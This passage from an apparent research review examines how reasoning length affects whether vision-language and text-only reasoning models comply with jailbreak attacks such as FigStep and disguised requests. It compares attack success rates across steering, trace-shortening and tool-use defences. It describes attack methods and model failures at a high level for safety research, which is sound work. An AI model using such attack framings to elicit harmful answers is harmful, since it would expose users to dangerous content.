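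The hypothesis fits safety-awareness tests better, because a model that misses a detail in the image can also miss the danger. For example, a model that overlooks how many hamburgers are in a photograph is unlikely to warn against eating them all. R1-Onevision's lower score on SIUO is consistent with this, but Kimi-VL-Thinking also reasons at length and its score went up.

A direct test would measure attention to the image and the request, along with the harmfulness of the answer, in the same responses. It would then show the image again or repeat the request halfway through the reasoning trace. If loss of attention were the cause, this reminder should restore refusals even without mentioning safety. The studies that showed the image again measured only reasoning and perception.

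### Longer reasoning in text-only models

The direct evidence on reasoning length and harmful compliance comes from models that do not process images. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited how long DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes could reason. On StrongREJECT, a set of plain harmful requests, the attack success rate fell fairly steadily as the limit shrank from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and it was lowest with reasoning turned off. In these results, models were less safe when they reasoned for longer, although the paper introduces the finding as a positive link between length and safety.

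On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, the rate stayed high from 1,024 tokens of reasoning down to 32 and dropped sharply only when almost none was left. Gradual dilution would not produce this pattern, because 32 tokens take little attention away from a request. The first few tokens of reasoning seem to matter most. The steadier fall on StrongREJECT fits dilution better, although a model cut off mid-plan may also give a vaguer answer, which a judge would rate as less harmful.

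*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that internal signs of refusal and attention to the harmful request both weaken as text-only reasoning gets longer. However, this result comes from an attack designed to prolong the reasoning.

Other text-only results suggest that what a trace contains matters more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of each trace that dealt with safety. On one set of disguised requests, where traces averaged 743 tokens, safety took up 27.9% of the reasoning before refusals and 15.7% before harmful answers. The share also fell as attacks became more complex. The link between safety reasoning and refusal may not be causal, because a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

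*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) varied the reasoning in safety training examples. Short reasoning protected models about as well as long reasoning. Examples with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or made the model reason worse. The longer examples mostly added possible motives for a request, which rarely changed the verdict.

### Mistakes that build up along a chain

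A long chain could also reduce safety without any loss of attention, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. In *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (AAAI, 2026), Cai, Liu and colleagues attribute one kind of failure to the difficulty of maintaining "safety alignment through long-chain reasoning". They study requests that combine a harmless image and harmless text into something dangerous. In their example, a picture shows disinfectant and toilet cleaner, and the user asks about using them. A model that works out the quantities without recognizing that the mixture produces chlorine gas could poison the user.

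The argument is that an error at one step carries over into later steps. If a model had a 2% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovered, it would still be right 82% of the time after 10 steps but only 36% of the time after 50. Real models can correct themselves, so these figures only illustrate the argument.

Cai and colleagues do not measure how failures change with the length of the chain. Many of the models that did badly in their tests, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT, had no special training in long reasoning, so reasoning training cannot have caused their failures.

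The paper's remedy is to improve the reasoning rather than shorten it. Cai and colleagues wrote 4,779 examples with reference reasoning, had the model try different continuations at each step, and trained it to prefer those that led to a safe answer. On a test of image and text combinations, LLaVA-NeXT's attack success rate fell from 78.88% to 50.36%. Training can therefore improve the steps of a chain, but this result is not evidence that the number of steps caused the original failures.

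### Cutting the reasoning short

If length were the main cause, removing the reasoning should remove most of the harm. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal and colleagues compared two methods that remove the reasoning with two defences that keep it. The table gives averages across their reasoning models.

| Method | Attack success rate, % | Reasoning accuracy, % |
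|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.01 | 63.51 |
| Empty trace | 31.09 | 54.41 |
| Shortened trace | 31.78 | 52.98 |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.75 | 60.86 |
| "Wait, think safely" after an unsafe step | 5.30 | 63.46 |

Shortening the reasoning trace reduced harm no more than emptying it did, and more than two-thirds of the harm remained in both cases. Adding one sentence about safety at the start reduced harm almost as much without cutting the reasoning.

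The response times suggest that an empty trace did not always produce a short response. For LLaVA-CoT, the average time fell from 8.68 to 2.81 seconds, but for R1-Onevision it fell only from 7.62 to 6.69. Some of R1-Onevision's reasoning may have moved into its answers. The experiment is therefore a better test of the effect of length for LLaVA-CoT than for R1-Onevision, and the average over all the models may understate the effect of actually shortening the reasoning.

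Ghosal and colleagues then tested when an intervention has to happen by allowing the safety reminder only in the first m steps of the trace. They ran this on LlamaV-o1, R1-Onevision and OpenVLThinker, with a different attack test for each. In all three models, the attack success rate fell steeply within the first one to three steps, and intervening for longer reduced it only slightly more.

These results suggest that the course of a response is usually set early. That is hard to reconcile with the attention hypothesis, because the early steps have the least text to draw attention away from the image and request. If a longer trace diluted attention, an early reminder should also lose its influence as the trace grows, but the models mostly stayed safe after the reminders stopped.

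The experiment does not prove that harm always begins in the first few steps, because an early reminder stays in the text and can affect every later step, including one where the problem would otherwise have arisen. Intervening only in later steps would show whether a response can still be redirected once it has begun to go wrong.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

If an early decision carries through to the answer, harmful answers should usually follow harmful reasoning. Fang and colleagues gave R1-Onevision, MM-Eureka-Qwen and Mulberry-Qwen 1,000 attack prompts, 100 from each of ten categories, and rated the models' reasoning traces and answers separately. They found that 93.7% of the harmful answers followed an unsafe reasoning trace.

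They also report that 90.9% of unsafe traces ended in a harmful answer, so the other 9.1% must have ended in a safe one. That rate of self-correction is lower than the paper's three other figures, which range from 12.4% to 16.9%, though the 12.4% may describe only some of the models. On these figures, a model recovers from unsafe reasoning between one time in eleven and one time in six.

The FigStep results from Lou and colleagues look very different. In the earlier breakdown for R1-Onevision, 29.4 of the 72.2 percentage points of harmful answers, or 40.7%, came after a trace judged safe. The table gives the same calculation for three other models and shows how often each kind of trace led to a harmful answer. It omits Kimi-VL-Thinking because that model's published shares add up to only 91.6%.

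| Model | Harmful answers that followed a safe trace, % | Safe traces that led to a harmful answer, % | Unsafe traces that led to a harmful answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 40.7 | 68.4 | 75.1 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 35.6 | 77.4 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-R1V | 43.8 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| QVQ-Preview | 65.8 | 65.4 | 84.6 |

A safe reasoning trace gave little protection against a harmful answer on this test. For R1-Onevision, it lowered the chance of one by less than 7 percentage points. The share of unsafe traces that the models self-corrected ranged from 9.1% for Skywork-R1V to 24.9% for R1-Onevision.

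The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Fang and colleagues took their categories from MM-SafetyBench, where the usual instruction is to list the steps of an activity, so a model is likely to work through those steps in its trace. In FigStep, the model has to fill in an empty list, so it can use the trace to work out the list's format and give the harmful details only in the answer.

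Some of the safe verdicts could also be the judge's mistakes, because a trace that refers only to "the activity in the picture" looks harmless without the picture. *GuardTrace-VL* gives an example where the trace explains how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, while the answer recommends calling a professional. A judge that reads only the text cannot tell what equipment the trace is about. Having the same judge rate the FigStep traces with and without their images would show how many of the safe verdicts are wrong.

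Some safe traces may end in harmful answers because the model becomes much less inclined to refuse just before it answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to track refusal through the traces of several text-only reasoning models. The probe's refusal score dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the trace. The researchers traced the drop mainly to attention heads that suppress refusal.

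This mechanism involves attention but differs from dilution, in which the signal should weaken gradually as the trace draws attention away from it, rather than at the same closing tokens every time. If vision-language models behave the same way, an early decision is not always final, and checking only the first few steps would miss some failures. Nobody has yet run the probe on the FigStep responses, so this remains one of several possible explanations.

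### Extra steps that made models safer

More steps before an answer do not always make a model less safe. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can call an image tool, such as an object detector, and use the picture it returns. Each model first solved a harmless visual puzzle with the tool, then received one of 202 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. A judge read only the final answer to that request.

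The table compares this with answering the request directly. In the last column, the model had an earlier harmless text exchange but received no image from a tool. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | After using an image tool | After a text exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 22.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6 | 28.2 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1 | 23.8 | 38.1 |
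| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0 | 21.8 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0 | 39.1 | 51.0 |

Tian and colleagues report an average relative reduction of around 30%. The simple mean of the seven reductions in the table is about 35%, or 14.6 percentage points. With only 202 requests, Llama-4-Scout's fall of 6.9 points could be due to chance, but chance is much less likely to explain the overall pattern.

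The content of the returned image made little difference. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate was 24.8% when the researchers substituted a harmless picture, 26.2% for an unsafe-looking one and 25.7% for a blank or noisy one. The benefit therefore does not seem to come from useful visual evidence. Tian and colleagues propose that using the tool shifts the model's internal state towards one associated with safer responses, and report that experiments on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B support this.

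The tool use came before the harmful request, whereas a long reasoning trace comes between the request and the answer. This is therefore a poor test of whether such a trace dilutes attention to the request. The attack success rate also doesn't distinguish refusals from answers that are unhelpful or off topic. Reading a sample of the safe responses would show whether the tool made the models more cautious or just worse at following the next instruction.
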